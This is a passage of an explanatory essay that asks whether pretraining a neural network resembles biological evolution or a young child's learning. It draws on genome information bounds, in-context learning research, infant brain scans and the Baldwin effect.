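With *N* = 10,000 and *C* = 0.03, the bound allows 600 bits per generation. Hledík and colleagues work out that a million generations at this rate could fill a tenth of the human genome, but they think this is unlikely to have happened, since some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have undone earlier gains. Over Grimmer's 4,000 generations, the three estimates give:

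| Estimate | Bits per generation | Total over 4,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Worden's limit, with four offspring per pair | 1 | 500 bytes |
| Example from Hledík and colleagues | 600 | 300 kilobytes |
| MacKay's model | 10,000 | 5 megabytes |

Even on the most generous of these figures, the 730 billion words heard by our ancestors could have left at most a few megabytes in the genome, and those megabytes also had to cover everything else under selection. Grimmer's comparison therefore holds for the amount of data going in but not for the amount of information retained.

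Knowledge of objects has had much longer to evolve than grammar has. Worden notes that trilobites had complex eyes 540 million years ago, and animals have had to deal with solid, persisting things ever since. This makes innate knowledge of objects easier to explain than a detailed innate grammar. Worden concludes that human language must rest mainly on abilities that other primates already had, because little new brain design could have evolved in the last two million years.

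### Weights and context

Patel, who doubted that pretraining resembles evolution, suggested another comparison to Karpathy, between what a model stores for each token it trains on and what it stores for each token in its current input. The first figure is easy to reproduce for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3:

70 billion weights × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

Patel's figure of 0.07 bits per token assumes that every bit of every weight holds something learned, which is too generous. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which can only be memorised, and found that GPT-style models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. That lowers Patel's figure to 0.017 bits per token. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a lower estimate of 2 bits per weight, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*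 (2026) measured about 0.8 in its own family of small models, which would mean 0.004 bits per token.

The second figure concerns the numbers that a model keeps for each token in its input so that later tokens can draw on them. Llama 3's 70-billion-weight version has 80 layers, and in each layer it keeps 16 lists of 128 numbers per token, at two bytes a number:

80 × 16 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

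This is the 320 kilobytes that Patel quoted, and dividing it by 0.075 bits gives his 35-million-fold difference. His arithmetic is right, but the comparison is misleading because the stored numbers are computed from the tokens and the fixed weights, so they hold no more information about the input than the tokens do. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token carries at most log₂(128,000) ≈ 17 bits. The context therefore holds about 230 times as much information per token as the weights, or 1,000 times with the 3.6-bit figure. That difference still supports Karpathy's description of the weights as a "hazy recollection" of the training data and the context as working memory.

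If pretraining is like evolution, in-context learning corresponds most naturally to a lifetime's learning. The rates fit this analogy reasonably well, since pretraining absorbs little from each token and in-context learning absorbs a lot, but the totals don't. A context of a million tokens carries at most 17 million bits, or about two megabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes of weights. In people, the inherited part is the smaller one. The genome holds at most 0.8 gigabytes, while 10¹⁴ synapses could hold 12,500 gigabytes at just one bit each. Learning need not fill all that capacity, but experience can change a person's brain throughout life, whereas a model's context doesn't change its weights.

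### Which mismatches matter

Llama 3 is too large for either analogy to fit well. Even at 3.6 bits per weight, it stores about 40 times as much information as a human genome can hold, and its training data contained hundreds of thousands of times as many words as a four-year-old has heard.

The version of V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of video has 326 million weights, according to Su and colleagues. That is about 0.65 gigabytes at 16 bits each, or about 150 megabytes if the 3.6-bit figure also applies to video networks. Either total would fit inside a human genome, although the larger one would leave little room for information about the rest of the body. So the storage objection, though a strong reason to doubt that a language model is like a newborn, is much weaker against a network that has learned about objects.

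A defender of the evolution reading can reply that pretraining only has to produce a capable starting point, as evolution does, and that the sizes needn't match. That is a fair position, but anyone who sets aside the mismatch in storage can't then rely on a match in data, so Grimmer's coincidence no longer counts as evidence. Similarly, defenders of the development reading can say that children learn more from each word than a network does, but then they have to explain that efficiency, which nativists already attribute to innate structure.

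## Is pretraining an evolution-like process that produces a learner?

If pretraining, like evolution, only has to deliver a capable starting point, its defenders need to explain what that starting point can do. A human newborn can do very little but goes on to learn a great deal, so the comparison to evolution is most convincing if pretraining also produces something that learns.

### Learning to learn

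Meta-learning is training that improves how well a system learns, and not only how well it performs. It has two loops. In the inner loop the system learns a single task, such as telling two unfamiliar letters apart from a few examples. The outer loop runs across many tasks and adjusts the starting point so that the next inner loop goes better. When both loops adjust weights, the outer loop looks for the starting weights θ that make this quantity as small as possible:

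E_T [ L_T( A(θ, D_T) ) ]

D_T is a small set of examples from a task T. The inner loop, A, starts from θ and adapts the weights to those examples. L_T is the error of the adapted weights on new examples from the same task, and E_T is the average over tasks. Ordinary training leaves out A and minimises the error of θ itself.

Grimmer compares an objective that counts only the error at the end of the inner loop to a final exam. A variant adds up the errors throughout the inner loop, like marks for regular assignments, so it also rewards learning quickly. In the biological version, each lifetime is an inner loop and the outer loop runs across generations.

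### How predicting text trains a learner

Pretraining a language model has no separate inner loop. The weights stay fixed while the network works through a document, and gradient descent changes them afterwards. It reduces this sum:

Σ_d Σ_t −log p_w( token t of document d | tokens 1 to t−1 )

This sums the errors that a network with weights *w* makes in predicting the next token at every position *t* in every document *d*. With base-2 logarithms, the error is 6.6 bits if the network gave the correct token a probability of 1 in 100, and 1 bit if that probability was 1 in 2.

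Since the weights can't change within a document, the network can do better on later tokens only by using the earlier ones. Each document therefore works like a small task that comes with its own examples. The training loss sums over every position, so it counts predictions throughout the document, not only at the end. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes pretraining in the same way, with adaptation within a document as the inner loop and learning across documents as the outer loop.

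| | Explicit meta-learning | Evolution | Pretraining a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner loop | Learning one task | One lifetime | Reading one document |
| What the inner loop changes | The weights | The brain | The activations (temporary numbers computed from the input) |
| What the outer loop changes | The starting weights | The genome | The weights |

Lampinen and colleagues argue that any data in which earlier items help to predict later ones will produce some in-context learning. Their simplest case is repeating a piece of information after a delay. A model trained on this task can store and repeat patterns that were not in its training data. Working out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" requires slightly more than repetition, and learning a new task from examples requires more still.

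GPT-3 can learn from examples in its input, although nobody designed it to. Gwern offers an explanation in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. A small model can memorise some of the sums in its training data, but the internet contains far too many to memorise, so beyond a certain point the most efficient way to predict them is to do arithmetic. If the procedures also vary from page to page, the most efficient solution is a general ability to learn procedures.

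### A worked example

Suppose that a web page lists homes for sale in an expensive town, with a size and a price on each line. Every home costs €5,000 per square metre, but the typical price in the training data was €2,000. A sensible reader could estimate the local price per square metre like this:

estimate = (c × 2,000 + Σ size × price) / (c + Σ size²)

The sums run over the homes listed so far, and c sets how much evidence it takes to move the estimate away from the typical price. With c = 2,500, the guesses for a home of 120 square metres, which really costs €600,000, improve quickly:

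| Homes seen so far | Estimated price per m² | Guess for 120 m² |
|---|---|---|
| None | €2,000 | €240,000 |
| 50 m² at €250,000 | €3,500 | €420,000 |
| The first home, and 100 m² at €500,000 | €4,500 | €540,000 |
| The first two homes, and 150 m² at €750,000 | €4,800 | €576,000 |

This is a form of ridge regression, a standard statistical method. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that it gives the ideal estimate when the hidden rule and the noise in the data both follow bell curves. A model that computed it would not need to change its weights while reading the list. The weights would supply the typical price and the formula, including c, and the web page would supply everything else.

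A real language model may behave less neatly. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on a bare version of the problem, with up to 49 pairs of numbers labelled only X and Y. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) reports that models can make numerical predictions from less data when the variables have meaningful names, presumably because a word like "price" supplies prior information similar to the €2,000.

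### The argument for the evolution reading

Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, maps gradient descent to human evolution and in-context learning to human learning. He starts from four ways in which training a network differs from human learning:

- Networks have separate phases for training and use.
- They need far more text than any person reads.
- Fine-tuning them on a new skill takes a large dataset, whereas a person may need only an explanation or a few examples.
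- Training on one skill can wipe out another, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting.

All four stop looking strange when he compares training with evolution, which is also slow and data-hungry and can lose old abilities. A person's learning then corresponds to what the model does with its input, where a few examples are often enough. *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* proposes nearly the same mapping, in which DNA corresponds to the weights and evolution to the training loop.

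*Rethinking supervised learning* (Hernandez-Garcia, 2020) had made a similar case about vision. Hernandez-Garcia argued that evolution gives a child a "pre-trained model", so training a network from scratch may be more like simulating evolution than like an adult learning a new concept. He was responding to researchers who often said that a child needs one picture of a giraffe to recognise giraffes, while a network needs thousands. He also thought that they underestimated how much infants see and how much help they get from other people. His argument explains why the comparison is unfair, but it doesn't establish that all of pretraining corresponds to evolution.

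Whether pretraining is like evolution matters to a dispute in linguistics over innate grammar. Some researchers say that language models refute an innate universal grammar because they master grammar without one. Van Oostendorp and D’Alessandro, in *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), reply that this confuses three processes. Maturation is the unfolding of an innate language faculty, which exposure to speech only triggers. Learning builds up gradually and depends fully on outside input. Evolution is blind variation and selection over generations. They classify pretraining as evolution, so a trained model's grammar is no evidence of whether children learn theirs or grow into it.

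In Dutch, for example, speakers can shorten *dat is goed* ("that is good") to *das goed*, but they can't shorten *dat is* at the end of *ik weet wat dat is* ("I know what that is"). Parents don't teach this, yet children get it right. A language model may get it right too, but only after training on far more language than any child hears.

This defence of innate grammar works if the mapping is correct, but the essay isn't consistent about the mapping. It also describes the network's architecture, which engineers fix before training, as a "digital genome" that limits what training can find, much as universal grammar limits the languages a child can acquire. If the architecture is the genome, training corresponds to a child's development after birth, but the defence works only if the trained weights are the inherited part.

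van Oostendorp and D’Alessandro also make a prediction. If training has produced something like universal grammar, a trained model should learn a new human language from little data and struggle with an invented one that breaks the rules of universal grammar. The difficulty is that the model already knows many languages, and a newborn knows none. As Hernandez-Garcia points out, a Spanish speaker learning Italian can reuse much of what they know. A model might find the human language easier for the same reason, so the test would need a language unrelated to any in its training data.

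### How models learn from their input

The evolution reading treats in-context learning as real learning. Much of the early evidence came from linear regression, fitting a straight-line rule like the one for house prices. Researchers liked it because they knew the right answers in advance. Studies such as *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on many lists of numbers, each following its own hidden rule. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), these studies showed that the trained networks could imitate gradient descent and ridge regression without any change to their weights.

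The imitation is possible because of attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different positions in its input as a weighted sum. Take an estimate *e* of the price per square metre, starting at zero, and the error ½ Σ (price − *e* × size)². One step of gradient descent changes the estimate to

new *e* = η × Σ size × price

Attention can compute that sum from the list. For the three homes above, the sum is 175 million, so a step size η of 1/35,000 brings the estimate to €5,000 in one step. Harder problems take several steps, which successive layers can carry out.

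This shows what a transformer can do after training only on regression, but it is much weaker evidence about models trained on ordinary text. In the interview with Patel, Karpathy thought it possible that language models run "a small gradient descent loop" internally but said nobody knew. *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* argued against the idea for GPT models.

Later research has focused on attention heads, the units within each layer that combine information from different tokens. Induction heads find an earlier match for the current pattern and help the model retrieve what followed it. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the French word". *When Context Sticks* (2026) reports that Yin and Steinhardt compared the two in several language models and found that the larger models depend mainly on function-vector heads to learn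 from a few examples. Induction heads may be a precursor that develops earlier in training. Researchers can transfer some task representations to another prompt, where they make the model perform the task without any examples. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that these transferable representations become active only now and then, at key tokens.

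Such representations do not show whether the model learns a task or recognises one it already knows. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) cites a finding that replacing the labels in the examples with random ones barely affected performance, which suggests recognition. Other evidence points to learning. Lampinen and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models worked through a series of related tasks in one input and learned later tasks faster than earlier ones. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that altered the internal representations of Llama and Qwen models, and concludes that structure the models form while reading the input helps produce their answers.

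Whether training produces a learner or a recogniser may depend on when it stops. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) studies a simple system trained on 16 regression tasks. The system first learns the average of the tasks, then a general method that also works on new ones, and finally the 16 tasks themselves. Its error on new tasks is lowest in the middle stage and then rises, because with so few tasks the best strategy for the training objective is to treat every input as one of the 16. Language models presumably don't go this far because ordinary text contains vastly more tasks.

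### A single path instead of a population

Evolution acts on random mutations across a population, whereas gradient descent calculates each change to a single set of weights. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro call each step a small mutation, but they define evolution as blind variation, and a calculated step isn't blind. Buckman replies that, under a few assumptions, the expected change in a trait under selection follows the gradient of fitness, and Grimmer derives a similar result.

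That reply addresses the direction of change, but evolution and pretraining still differ in what the outer loop can pass on. Pope (2023) points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that each generation of animals learns a great deal, but that learning is lost when the animals die. Selection only slightly shifts the balance of inherited traits. Gradient descent uses the correct token at every position, so a document's content can go directly into the weights. After training on enough pages about the expensive town, the model will be able to predict the town's prices before it is given the list.

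Unlike evolution, pretraining has no population, but this matters little for whether it can produce a learner, because a single directed search can also find a good starting point. It matters more that pretraining adjusts the weights directly on documents, because this fills the starting point with facts.

### Learning that leaves no trace

A language model loses what it learned in context when the input ends, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a kind of long-term memory loss. People keep much of what they learn and build on it. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* argues that a person who stopped updating their knowledge would be like an amnesiac, unable to follow a conversation. A language model can follow a conversation because the conversation stays in its input, but it starts the next one with the same weights.

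Engineers can let the weights change during use, with mixed results. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), this lowered the prediction error of standard models by 5–20% over a document, but the models retrieved nothing from the updated weights on eight tests of knowledge and long inputs. Writing facts into the weights in the same way damaged the models' reasoning. Distilling a conclusion into a small add-on to the network worked as well as putting the conclusion in the input. A model can therefore keep a lasting trace of what it processes, but this took a separate training procedure, whereas a brain stores experience automatically.

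*Nested Learning* (2025) attributes the problem to the design of current models, in which nothing moves from the context, where learning is fast, to the weights, where it is slow. *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) matches in-context learning to the way people learn quickly by working out rules, and learning in the weights to the way they learn slowly by trial and error. People learn in both ways within one lifetime, so this mapping puts pretraining on the side of development. The mapping is natural if in-context learning is too short-lived to represent everything a person learns in a lifetime.

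### Knowledge or an algorithm?

Buckman concedes that a model at "birth", when a session begins, knows far more than a baby. Patel put a more general form of this objection to Karpathy, arguing that evolution gives us the algorithm for finding knowledge, not really the knowledge itself, whereas pretraining seems to give a model the knowledge. He allowed that the comparison would still hold if what matters about pretraining is that it teaches a model how to learn.

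Karpathy answered that pretraining does two unrelated things. It picks up knowledge, and it builds the internal circuits that make in-context learning possible. He would like to strip out much of the knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core", because he suspects that models rely too much on what they remember. In the house example, this would mean deleting the €2,000 and keeping the formula. But some knowledge is part of what makes a good learner. Real prices are noisy, and a learner with no idea of a typical price would be badly misled if the first home on the list were unusual.

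Nativists also reject Patel's premise. If Spelke is right about core knowledge, evolution gives newborns expectations about objects as well as a way of learning. Chicks raised in controlled conditions and deer mice raised by foster mothers both seem to inherit more than a learning algorithm. Evolution doesn't supply particular facts, such as the price of a house or the capital of France, because these change too quickly, or matter too little to survival, for selection to act on them.

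Experiments with small networks show a similar division. In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) trained a transformer to label images of handwritten characters, drawn from a set of 1,623. Each input showed two characters, each labelled 0 or 1, and the network had to label another image of one of them. It could copy the label from its input or recall it from its weights. To find out which it did, they gave it inputs whose labels conflicted with the current ones. The network copied when the labels changed often during training and the input was reliable, and relied on its weights when the labels stayed the same and the input contained mistakes.

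Ku and colleagues compare copying to plasticity, an organism's ability to develop differently in different conditions. Water fleas grow a protective helmet and a tail spine if they detect chemicals released by predators. In stable conditions, evolution can make such a response permanent. The biologist Conrad Waddington exposed fruit fly pupae to heat, which gave some of them wings without cross-veins, and bred from those flies until the trait appeared without heat. The networks did something similar when the labels never changed. They first copied from the input and later recalled from the weights.

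The parallel has limits. When the input was always right, the networks kept copying even though the labels never changed, whereas evolution tends to remove flexibility that takes resources to maintain and is no longer needed. Ku and colleagues claim only a functional similarity, in artificial tasks. The water flea is also a better match for recognition than for learning, since it switches between forms its genome already provides.

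These results support a modest version of the evolution analogy, in which both processes build in what stays constant and leave the rest for the individual to learn. Cain's argument from natural selection for core knowledge would then apply to pretraining too, since hidden objects continue to exist in nearly every training video, as they do in the natural world. But pretraining also stores much that evolution would not.

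### A newborn with a four-second lifetime

V-JEPA is a simpler case because it has learned nothing about capitals or house prices. According to Garrido and colleagues, it typically processes clips of three to four seconds. If pretraining is like evolution, those seconds are its whole lifetime. A five-month-old infant has been awake for the equivalent of more than a million such clips.

V-JEPA does adapt a little to what it sees. To pass an object-permanence test, it has to keep track of an object that has just gone out of sight, much as in the simple memory task that Lampinen and colleagues describe. But it has no time during the test to learn that hidden objects continue to exist, so that expectation has to come from its weights.

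V-JEPA's short lifetime makes it a poor test of whether pretraining produces a learner. Even the infants in the drawbridge study learned during the experiment, watching the screen swing until they lost interest. V-JEPA cannot carry that kind of habituation from one clip to the next. To give it the four days of rearing that Wood and colleagues gave their chicks, researchers would have to resume gradient descent, so the same process would represent both evolution before birth and learning after it.

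A video model with a much longer window would allow a better experiment. Researchers could show it a series of events that follow an unfamiliar rule, such as objects that always change colour behind a screen, and measure whether its prediction error falls from one event to the next while its weights stay fixed. If it did, the model would be learning about objects somewhat as language models learn from examples in a prompt. V-JEPA's window holds at most one or two such events.

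## Is pretraining closer to the learning of a young child?

V-JEPA learns something lasting only when gradient descent changes its weights. Children also keep what they learn through lasting changes in the brain, many of them in the strengths of synapses, so in this respect pretraining looks more like childhood than evolution. Pretraining and childhood also produce similar kinds of knowledge. A language model learns the words of particular languages and the names of particular people, and a child learns its parents' faces and the words they use. No genome could list these. Because the network starts with random weights, whatever it knows beyond its design must come from its training data.

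Infants also adapt their perception to their surroundings. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, give two examples. At six months, infants can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces and lost this ability for others. Newborns can distinguish speech sounds from many languages, but between six and twelve months they get better at the sounds of their own language and worse at foreign ones. Dupoux and colleagues call this learning from observation, and they also include infants' surprise at impossible events in this category. They give V-JEPA as an example of an algorithm that learns this way.

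### Why babies are helpless for so long

Cusack and colleagues base their case for the comparison on the question of why children take about a year to walk when horses can walk on the day they are born. One long-standing explanation is that a pelvis suited to walking upright leaves a narrow birth canal, so babies must be born while their heads are small and their brains immature. Another is that the mother's body can't supply enough energy for a longer pregnancy.

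Both explanations assume that a newborn's brain is unusually immature, and Cusack and colleagues argue that it isn't. They rely on a model that lines up 271 events in brain development across 18 species of mammal. The events happen in much the same order in every species, and the model's predicted ages correlate with the measured ones at r = 0.993. Birth comes early in this sequence for mice and relatively late for humans. Scans also support their argument, showing that regions whose activity rises and falls together in adults already do so in newborns, including the networks for vision, hearing and movement.

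A baby's brain is ready to learn long before the baby can do much, so Cusack and colleagues think infants use their helpless months for something like pretraining. As with a pretrained network, the benefit would come later.

Their evidence for the benefit comes from machine learning. A large network trained directly on one task tends to overfit, learning quirks of its examples and doing badly on new ones. Pretraining on broad data makes overfitting less likely and speeds up later learning. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) reports the same effect in a small model inspired by infant development. The pretrained version did better than one that started from random weights, whatever amount of task data both received, and the gap was widest when they received the least. Pretraining can also help with movement. A simulated body trained by rewards to walk has to be completely retrained before it can run, but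 one that first learns by watching, and only later by acting, adapts easily to new tasks.

These results show that a long period of watching can be useful, but they don't show that this is why babies are helpless. Cusack and colleagues accept that learning to balance on two legs and the large growth of the human brain in its first two years may also delay walking. Another difficulty they mention is that macaques have a shorter helpless period yet seem to represent what they see much as humans do.

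The evidence about maturity is another reason to doubt that a network with random weights resembles a newborn. The proposal makes more sense if infants are training a network that already has a lot of structure, and Cusack and colleagues list the biases that infants get from their genes among their open questions.

Their theory has two stages, so the brain systems that classify things and choose actions should join in only after the helpless period. They suggest the anterior or medial temporal lobes for classifying and the frontal lobes for choosing actions. Scans showing that infants rely on these systems from the start would count against the theory, and some findings they cite already point that way. The hippocampus, which lies in the medial temporal lobe, responds to learned sequences of pictures at three months, and paying attention engages the prefrontal cortex early in the first year.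 Learning sequences and paying attention are not quite the same as naming an object or deciding what to do, but the two stages do not look clearly separate.

### Do babies only watch?

Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu (2025), in *'Helpless' infants are active, goal-directed agents*, agree that infants learn from statistical patterns, but reject the idea of a first stage in which this learning is cut off from goals and actions. Between two and five months, babies begin to make sounds to get adults to respond. By three months, their own experience of acting changes what they expect other people to do. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) describes a classic experiment from the 1970s, in which psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a mobile to a baby's foot. Three-month-olds kicked to make the mobile move, varied their kicks and watched what happened.

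Zettersten and colleagues also argue that the theory wrongly predicts that children who walk early will be worse at learning afterwards, because they have had less "pretraining". Children who walk earlier tend to talk earlier too. This is weaker evidence against the theory than the examples of early action, because a child whose brain matures quickly might both walk and talk early for that reason.

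Zettersten and colleagues prefer to explain infants' long dependence by social learning. Babies recruit adults for this learning by crying, smiling and seeking eye contact. The two accounts can be tested against each other because Cusack and colleagues predict that infants learn about the non-social world at least as quickly as they learn about people.

The two sides may be describing different parts of the brain. In *Infant action and cognition*, Blumberg and Adolph (2023) defend their view that the motor cortex develops too slowly to support rich interpretations of what infants do. If older structures beneath the cortex control a young baby's eyes and limbs, the baby could pursue goals from birth while its cortex mostly learned from observation. But then the youngest infants' looking times may be poor evidence of what their cortex has learned, which would be a problem for research on object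 permanence. In *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*, Liu, Raz and colleagues dispute Blumberg and Adolph's view of infants' gaze.

### What two-month-olds' brains distinguish

Measuring the cortex directly avoids the question of what controls gaze. For *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, Cusack's group in Dublin scanned 130 awake infants of about two months, and about half as many at nine months. After discarding scans with too much movement, the group had data from 101 of the younger infants and 44 of the older ones. They also scanned 17 adults for comparison. The infants listened to nursery rhymes in the scanner while pictures loomed towards them. The 36 pictures showed 12 kinds of thing, such as cats, trees and shopping carts, with three pictures of each.

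For each brain region, the researchers measured how similar the patterns of activity were for every pair of pictures, 630 pairs in all. Two pictures of cats, for example, might produce more similar patterns than a cat and a fence. The researchers then calculated how well each region's table of similarities for infants agreed with the one for adults, where 1 means that both rank the pairs in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The same kind of table can be made from a network's layers, so the method can compare a brain with a network even though they have no parts in common.

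| Region | Agreement with adults at 2 months | At 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex, which handles simple features | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ventral visual cortex, which helps to recognise things | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Lateral occipital cortex, which responds to whole objects in adults | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The ventral cortex already grouped the pictures by category at two months, even after the researchers controlled for size, colour and simple aspects of shape. It also separated animate things from inanimate ones, weakly at two months (0.20) and much more strongly at nine months (0.55). The lateral region processes visual information earlier, but showed no sign of grouping by category in infants. So categories don't seem to develop step by step from the simplest stage of vision to the most complex.

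The researchers also showed the pictures to AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, once with random weights and once fully trained. The trained network matched the brains better than the untrained one at every age, including two months. Training without labels, which is closer to an infant's situation, gave a similar pattern. The infants' ventral cortex was most like the network's later layers, which respond to complex features.

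Both readings can explain this. On the development reading, the infants had already learned features like those the network learned from photographs. Two months at ten waking hours a day is about 600 hours of looking. If a baby takes in a new object every ten seconds, as Cusack and colleagues roughly estimate, it has had more than 200,000 chances to learn. On the evolution reading, an infant should resemble the trained network from the start. The researchers leave open whether the categories were learned in two months or whether a biological mechanism was ready at birth. They doubt that experience alone explains the categories, because two-month-olds have blurry vision and poor colour vision.

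The pictures included shopping carts and crabs. Evolution can't have prepared anyone for shopping carts, and few two-month-olds have seen many crabs, so the infants probably had general visual features that happen to separate such things. Either evolution or a few weeks of looking might supply those features. The distinction between animate and inanimate things grew between two and nine months, which is better evidence of learning after birth, though the brain also matures in that time.

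The sample could help separate the effects of experience from those of maturation. Of the 130 younger infants, 29 were born prematurely. The researchers timed the scans by due date, so a premature baby had been looking at the world for longer than a full-term baby at the same stage of growth. If experience builds the categories, the premature babies should be ahead. The researchers plan to compare the two groups, but premature babies have a higher risk of brain injury, which could hide an advantage.

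### Where does evolution go?

If pretraining corresponds to a child's learning, something else has to correspond to evolution. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares the genome to the code that engineers write to train a network. The code sets the network's architecture, learning rule and loss function (the formula for the error), and running it corresponds to a lifetime of learning. Evolution produced the genome by selection over a very long time, while engineers produce the training code by designing and testing it, sometimes with automated searches to tune the settings.

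| In biology | On the evolution reading | On Byrnes's mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Pretraining | Engineers' search for a good design |
| The genome | The trained weights | The training code |
| Learning in one lifetime | Learning from the current input | Training |
| An adult's way of thinking | What the model does after reading its input | The trained network |

Byrnes's mapping avoids the mismatch in storage, because training code, like a genome, can be far smaller than the network it produces. But the fit isn't perfect, because engineers do more than evolution does. Dupoux and colleagues point out that engineers also choose the data and decide when to switch from one kind of training to another, whereas children do much of this for themselves.

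Byrnes thinks only part of the brain begins like an untrained network. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he proposes that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, which make up over 90% of the brain, learn from scratch. At first, their signals help the animal no more than random ones would. Experience can adjust the brainstem and hypothalamus, but they work from birth and do little or no learning of this kind. For example, mice have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to one that makes them run. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a similar division, with a cortex that starts out a bit like an uninitialised network.

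Learning from scratch is compatible with a lot of innate structure. Byrnes allows for innate learning rules, an innate large-scale wiring diagram, and learning rates that differ between brain regions and change with age. He rejects only the idea that innate weights already do something useful, which the phrase "evolutionary pretraining" implies.

One of Byrnes's arguments concerns the granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. The adult cerebellum has about 50 billion of them. He thinks their small-scale wiring is probably random, partly because the genome is too small to specify it and partly because genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of similar cells. If the mixing is random, whatever receives the mixed signals has to learn what they mean before it can use them. This is a good argument about the cells that do the mixing and their immediate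 targets, but it doesn't cover the whole cortex. Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from how many other facts the hypothesis has helped him explain, which is hard for anyone else to check.

The Dublin scans don't refute Byrnes's hypothesis, because two months may be long enough to learn, and learning may begin before birth. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* supports the second possibility, since its networks developed newborn-like organisation from prenatal kinds of input. The newly hatched chicks that kept track of hidden objects are harder for the hypothesis to explain, if it extends to birds. Byrnes would have to say that four days of watching an object in plain view taught them enough to do this, or that a circuit outside the learning parts of the brain did the tracking.

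His division also means that an untrained V-JEPA corresponds at most to a newborn's cortex, so its near-chance scores are not evidence about what the newborn's brainstem can do.

Infants also have biases that steer learning, which fall between fixed circuits and learned knowledge. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues report that newborns prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half, which draws their attention to faces, and that within months this becomes a preference for faces themselves. They treat such a bias as part of the learning mechanism rather than as knowledge the mechanism starts with. A pretrained network usually has nothing equivalent, because engineers choose its training data.

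### Too much data, no body and no order

The most obvious objection to comparing pretraining with a child's development is that pretraining uses far more data, though this objection is weaker for knowledge of objects than for language. Cusack and colleagues say that models use tens of thousands of times more data and energy than infants, and they list the cause as an open question. The data also differ in kind. Lin, Rust and colleagues found that current models that learn from images and language together depend on curated examples in which the words closely match the picture. Most of what infants see and hear matches more loosely, and the models fail to make use of that looser match.

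Pretraining is also passive. Dupoux and colleagues argue that a system that only observes cannot decide what data to look for next and has trouble telling causes from correlations. Some skills need action from the start. Children learning to walk begin by rolling and crawling, not by copying how adults move, then take a few wobbly steps and improve by trial and error.

Infants can learn a good deal by watching, sometimes more than by practice. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues describe an experiment in which infants who had watched an adult work a knob were better at repeating the action than infants who had only handled the knob themselves. They also cite studies in which infants who explored objects learned more about them than infants who merely watched. Which works better seems to depend on what there is to learn.

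Passivity should matter less for object permanence. Infants pass looking tests of it months before they can crawl, and the chicks had no chance to handle the object they followed. But infants do choose where to look, and they look longest at things that are neither too simple nor too complex for them. Engineers don't usually give a network that choice. V-JEPA trains on whatever clips come next, however easy or hard they are to predict at that point in its training.

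The remaining objection is that a child's experience comes in a particular order. A newborn sees a blurred world that sharpens over about six months. Head-mounted cameras show that faces become rarer in a child's view over the first two years and hands more common. Engineers usually shuffle their data instead, so that a network meets every kind of example throughout training, which helps avoid catastrophic forgetting.

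This difference is smaller than it seems, since engineers can also order training data. In one experiment that Zaadnoordijk and colleagues cite, networks trained first on blurred images and then on sharp ones performed and generalised better than networks trained only on sharp images. In another, temporarily degrading the input early in training permanently reduced networks' performance, even though gradient descent kept changing their weights. Poor input during an animal's critical periods does similar damage.

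The order of a child's experiences also depends on what the child can do. A baby who learns to sit can see further across the room, one who crawls sees a lot of floor, and one who walks can fetch a distant toy and carry it to its mother. Engineers who blur the early images set the schedule in advance. To imitate this part of childhood, they would need a network whose progress changed what it saw next.

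## What happens when evolution and lifetime learning are simulated as separate processes?

Ordinary pretraining is a single process, so comparing it with biology requires deciding whether it stands for evolution or for childhood. Some researchers avoid this choice by simulating both, with evolution as the outer loop and each network's lifetime of learning as the inner loop. These simulations can address when evolution builds knowledge in and when it leaves animals to learn for themselves, which neither reading of pretraining settles.

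### How learning can guide evolution

Animals don't pass on what they learn in their DNA, but James Mark Baldwin and C. Lloyd Morgan argued in 1896 that learning can still influence evolution. When animals can learn a useful skill, those that inherit part of it have less to learn and leave more offspring. Over many generations, genes can come to supply much of what earlier animals had to learn. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

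In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) showed how large the effect could be. Their imaginary organism has a brain with 20 possible connections, and only one arrangement is useful. An organism with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none. Each connection is controlled by its own gene. One form of the gene sets the connection correctly, another sets it incorrectly, and a third installs a switch that the organism sets for itself.

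Learning in this model is only guessing. The organism tries random settings of its switches, up to 1,000 times, and stops if it hits on the good arrangement. The sooner it succeeds, the more offspring it is likely to have:

fitness = 20 − 19 × *k* / 1,000

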